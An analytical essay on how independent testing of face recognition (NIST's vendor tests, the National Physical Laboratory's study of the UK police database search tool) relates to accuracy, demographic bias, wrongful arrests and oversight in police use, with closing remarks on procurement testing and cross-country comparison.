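NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covers identification software that developers submitted in 2018 as compiled code, which NIST could run but not read. NIST tested the software, without retraining or adjusting it, on photographs that developers could not use for training, mainly 26.6 million mugshots of 12.3 million people. Developers got technical feedback between rounds, and NIST published error rates beside each developer's name. Entry was free, and 51 companies and one university submitted 203 algorithms.

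The best face recognition algorithms fail to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches of a database of 12 million people. Error rates had fallen by a factor of about 100 since 2010, and at least 30 developers had beaten the best algorithm of late 2013. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that errors on NIST's mugshot searches fell a further fivefold between 2020 and 2025.

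The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives the industry's case that NIST's tests drive progress because developers use the results as a benchmark to improve against. In December 2019, NIST found that six suppliers' identification algorithms had no detectable differences in false matches between demographic groups. The FBI and US border officials were already buying from companies among those six.

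The improvement is real, because developers could not train on the secret photographs. It is less clear how much the tests contributed to it. NIST attributes the gains to deep neural networks, which developers would probably have applied to face recognition without the tests. But a public ranking gave slower companies a reason to adopt these networks and showed buyers which companies had adopted them.

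NIST itself said face recognition was not a solved problem. Many algorithms did much worse than the best, and one version of a developer's software could miss ten times as many people as another version. NIST advised users to check whether their installed software was older than the versions it had tested.

The low error rates also depended on good photographs. According to the federation, one algorithm missed about one match in 500 when comparing mugshots, but one in 30 when comparing visa photographs with pictures from a kiosk. Surveillance images are usually worse than either. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, add that NIST's largest test database holds photographs of 12 million people, while some systems search hundreds of millions of faces.

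Error rates also still differ between groups. Among the ten best verification algorithms in NIST's tests, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. Differences between countries in cameras, lighting or the number of wrongly labelled photographs may explain part of that gap. The chief scientist of a leading company told the federation that the ratio between racial groups is about 1.5 in practice, but he has an interest in a low figure.

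### The search tool on the Police National Database

Since 2013, British police have been able to run face searches on the Police National Database, an intelligence system that all forces share. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the database holds about 19 million custody photographs and that police run around 25,000 searches a month. An officer submits a picture, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and software from the company Cognitec returns a list of similar faces.

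The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. The match threshold is the score a photograph must exceed to appear on the list. Raising the threshold removes false matches, but it also removes some true ones. Testers measure false matches with the false positive identification rate (FPIR):

$$\text{FPIR} = \frac{\text{searches for people not in the database that return a match}}{\text{all searches for people not in the database}}$$

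In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes its test of the police's own version of the software. The laboratory took photographs of 401 volunteers from actors' agencies and the police cadets and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people.

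With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With a threshold, the results were:

| Threshold | Finds a person who is in the database | FPIR, all | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
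| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who are not in the database would return a false match about 0.4 times per 1,000 searches for white people, 40 for Asian people and 55 for Black people. Black women had the highest rate, at 99 per 1,000, compared with four for Black men and one for white women.

That is the source of the widely reported figure of "almost 100 times" for Black women compared with white women. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the exact ratio means little. The standard error of the 0.04% figure for white subjects is also 0.04%, as it would be if the figure came from a single false match. The ratio between Black and white women also falls to about five at a threshold of 0.7, where false matches are common for everyone.

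A strict threshold also produces unequal results. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it found 98% of the Asian subjects who were in the database, 91% of the white subjects and 87% of the Black subjects.

A false match mainly endangers the person whose custody photograph appears on the list, who may be suspected of a crime they did not commit. When the laboratory reweighted its results to match police arrest figures, Black women would make up about 9% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.7, although they account for only 1% of arrests among the groups tested.

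The share of matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the suspects are in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black suspects at a threshold of 0.8, and 100 of the suspects are in the database. The software will find about 99 of them, but it will also return false matches in about 50 of the other 900 searches, so about a third of the searches that return a match will point to the wrong person. If 500 of the suspects are in the database, that share falls to about one in 20. The laboratory could not measure this share because it depends on whom the police search for.

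Real searches differ from the test in other ways, so the laboratory's table does not give the real FPIR. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, and the police database is about 100 times as large as the test one. If each photograph in the database added the same independent chance of a false match, an FPIR of 2.7% in the test would become about 94% in the police database. Blurred probes probably lower the FPIR, since they tend to score lower against everyone.

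The police have also not disclosed their threshold. The Home Office reports that, at the setting the police use, the software finds over 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

### What police and officials did with the findings

Jones (2026), a Home Office minister, said in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that her department received draft findings of possible bias in March 2024 and first told ministers in October. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024.

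The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded by raising the threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of getting fewer leads, and the council restored the old threshold. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate, dates the reversal to November 2024, the same month the council had told chief constables about the higher threshold.

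The council's lead for the database, quoted by the news site DESIblitz, defended the reversal as the way to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm". This is a serious argument, since a missed match can leave a violent offender free. But a lead can be false. Raising the threshold cut the share of searches that returned a lead from 56% to 14%, or 420 fewer per 1,000 searches, and how much the police lost depends on how many of the missing leads pointed to the right person.

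Police could have found this out by taking a few hundred solved cases and checking how many correct matches scored between the two thresholds. They do not seem to have published such an analysis. They could also have tried a threshold in between. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false matches and missed only 1.6 more people in every 100. The increase in missed matches would probably be larger with security camera pictures, but the police were in a good position to measure it.

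The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. By then the Home Office had held the draft findings for about 20 months, and police had run roughly half a million searches in that time. The laboratory's report became public on 4 December 2025.

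Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* explains that police were also using an old version of the software, 5.5 from 2020, when the current version was 5.9. NIST's tests had recorded improvements in the newer versions. The Home Office could have checked these public results, as NIST had recommended in 2019, and learned that a better version was available.

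The Home Office has since bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests on the replacement, it reports that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups, and promises to monitor the new service in use. This is encouraging, but a finding of no significant variation doesn't rule out some variation. The first test included 111 Black volunteers. Even if a test with that many Black volunteers produced no false matches for them, the 3/*n* rule would still allow for false matches for up to 2.7% of Black people.

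The Home Office planned to try out the replacement algorithm in early 2026, but Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reported in November that the government now expects to make it available to police in 2027. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained the same month that police were still using the old algorithm at biased settings. More than two and a half years after the draft findings, the people in the database are still waiting for software that the government considers fair.

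Nobody knows how much harm the bias did. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody has counted the people officers questioned after a false match. The inspectorate could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch cites an earlier case of wrongful arrest, in which police held a man for nine hours.

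### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The US has better-documented cases. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine wrongful arrests linked to false face matches by March 2026, and most of those arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when detectives held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the carjacker was not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

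Because of these cases, one of the Security Industry Association's main arguments no longer holds. Writing about NIST's 2019 results, the association claimed that US police had used face recognition for more than a decade without a single known mistaken arrest.

People disagree about what went wrong. Some blame the algorithms, which make more false matches for Black people. The industry puts more weight on poor image quality, and the picture that led police to Gatlin was a grainy shot of a hooded, partly hidden face. Others blame the police, who arrested Gatlin without corroborating evidence and could have ruled out Woodruff by watching the video.

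Nine cases are too few to separate these causes, and most of the arrests probably resulted from more than one of them. A sharper picture might have led police to the right person, or a careful detective might have rejected the false match. The racial pattern is weaker evidence against the algorithms than it appears, because police who search for Black suspects more often will get more false matches of Black people. The National Physical Laboratory found that the mix of people in the probe pictures can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias on who appears on the lists.

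The count is a minimum, since it includes only cases that came to light. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it. Nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many of those arrests were mistaken.

Police in both countries rely on human review to stop false matches from leading to arrests. The industry association cites NIST's finding that trained people and software together do better than either alone. But reviewers see only the faces that the software picked out as most similar, so a false match is likely to look convincing to them too. The same problem arises when two models misread the same receipt. The federation warns that people may be unable to correct the software's mistakes, because these occur on the hardest cases.

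A witness who picks the suspect out of a line-up may also be confirming only that the software found a good lookalike. Evidence unrelated to the face, such as phone records or proof that the suspect was in another state, is a much better check.

### The steps between a measurement and reliable use

A national test protects people only if somebody tests the right configuration, publishes the result, sets operating rules, trains the users, monitors what happens and enforces the rules. The British police database had problems at nearly every step, while other users of face recognition handled some of these steps well.

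A configuration includes the match threshold as well as the software. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, tested Amazon's face recognition service at its default threshold of 80% and got false matches between 28 members of Congress and people in mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. That was a fair objection, but a hurried police department might use the default too.

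London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police took more care. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explains that the two forces knew from NIST's tests that their algorithm was good, then had the National Physical Laboratory test it in the ways they planned to use it. The laboratory found settings for live cameras at which there were no statistically significant differences between groups. The forces published the findings in April 2023, well before officials received the draft report on the national database.

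Police forces, rather than the testing laboratory, are responsible for operating rules and training. Some forces have no policy of their own on face searches and rely on thin national guidance. In a 2026 Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, nearly two thirds could not remember any training on face recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for identification evidence, but about a third of the officers surveyed were wrong or unsure about this. Only 13% of eligible users replied, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

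HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from the police inspectorate, adds that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a facial recognition match with further enquiries. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Police therefore do not always properly carry out the human review that officials present as the main safeguard.

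Few forces watch the results closely. LBC reports that national rules require each force to audit 1% of its face search records. Only two forces in England and Wales had audited the correct number, and ten had audited more than they needed to. Of the rest, seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not log in to the database, and 22 had sent in incomplete figures or none.

This wastes an opportunity to measure the national error rate. Police now make more than 300,000 search requests a year, so full compliance would produce about 3,000 audits. If the auditors checked a random sample and recorded whether each match was right, they could answer the question that the inspectorate could not. If the error rate were 5%, for example, their estimate would be accurate to within about 0.8 percentage points.

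The figures for London's live cameras show how useful better records can be. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Canmetin and colleagues note that an independent review of the police force's earlier trials could confirm only eight of 42 matches. The two figures may use different standards of proof, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it. The 2024–25 count excludes wanted people the cameras missed.

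Monitoring helps only if someone acts on the results. Essex Police paused its live cameras after it found possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In the US, federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition in its shops, after false matches led staff to confront and sometimes search customers. Rite Aid had used the technology for about eight years before the ban.

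To move enforcement earlier, the British government announced a law in November 2026 that would require independent evidence that police software does not discriminate and create an oversight body with the power to pause its use. Such a body could have stopped the police from restoring the old threshold without first showing that the benefits justified doing so. Parliament has not yet passed the law.

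Better testing alone can achieve little, as a rough calculation shows. If each of the six steps goes right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six will go right only 26% of the time. Perfect testing would raise that to 33%. In practice the steps affect one another, since a published result makes training and enforcement easier, so testing may help more than this. But no test can make up for an investigator who arrests someone based on a match alone.

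### Testing before the government buys

A government can also use tests to decide what to buy. This requires no new law, because any customer can refuse a product. The US government's testing centre, now called CAISSI, agreed in 2026 to support evaluation in federal procurement. There seems to be no public evidence yet that this has led an agency to reject, change or stop using an AI system. Outsiders would struggle to find such evidence even if it existed, because the centre's own assessments are unpublished.

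Face recognition is a more developed example. The Home Office chose Idemia's algorithm through an open competition, scoring the bidders' software partly on how it performed in the Home Office's own test environment. It then had the National Physical Laboratory test the winner. This probably got the police a better algorithm than comparing the bidders' marketing material would have. The police will know whether the algorithm leads to fewer false matches in their work only after they have used it for some time and kept proper records.

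The approach may work less well for the language models that federal agencies now buy, because their answers are harder to score and their suppliers update them often. NIST notes that face recognition software normally stays fixed until the customer upgrades it. The police database's problems came from software that nobody replaced, but a federal agency could have the opposite problem if its supplier replaces a model after the agency has tested it.

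To learn whether procurement tests work, the government could publish how many products failed, what suppliers changed, and how often agencies had serious problems with products that passed. It could also compare agencies that used the centre's help with similar ones that did not. But if the more careful agencies asked for help first, they might have had fewer problems anyway.

### What comparisons between countries can show

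No cross-country dataset seems to link a government's capacity to test AI with how reliably AI systems work in that country. Budgets and staff numbers are available for some institutes, but they measure spending rather than the quality of the tests. Outcomes are even harder to compare. The US has at least nine documented wrongful arrests, while British forces had reported none from the national database by November 2025. These figures are almost no help in judging which country's police are more reliable, because British forces kept poor records and the two countries count different things.

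Better measurement can make a country look worse. Suppose one country has 1,000 wrongful stops a year and discovers 10% of them, while another has 400 and discovers half. The second country will report 200 and the first only 100, although the second has fewer than half as many wrongful stops. A researcher who compared the published totals could wrongly conclude that testing and oversight cause mistakes.

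There are also very few countries to compare, and those that can afford a testing institute tend to have stronger courts, newspapers and regulators as well. Any of these might prevent or expose harm.

Comparing police forces within one country is more promising. All 43 forces in England and Wales can search the same national database with the same software, so differences between them in wrongful arrests would have to come from something other than the algorithm, such as training, local policies, picture quality or the kinds of crime they investigate. Two forces made more than 25,000 search requests each in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000, which gives researchers plenty of variation to study. If forces recorded what happened after each match, researchers could estimate how much difference good practice makes when everyone uses the same tested product.
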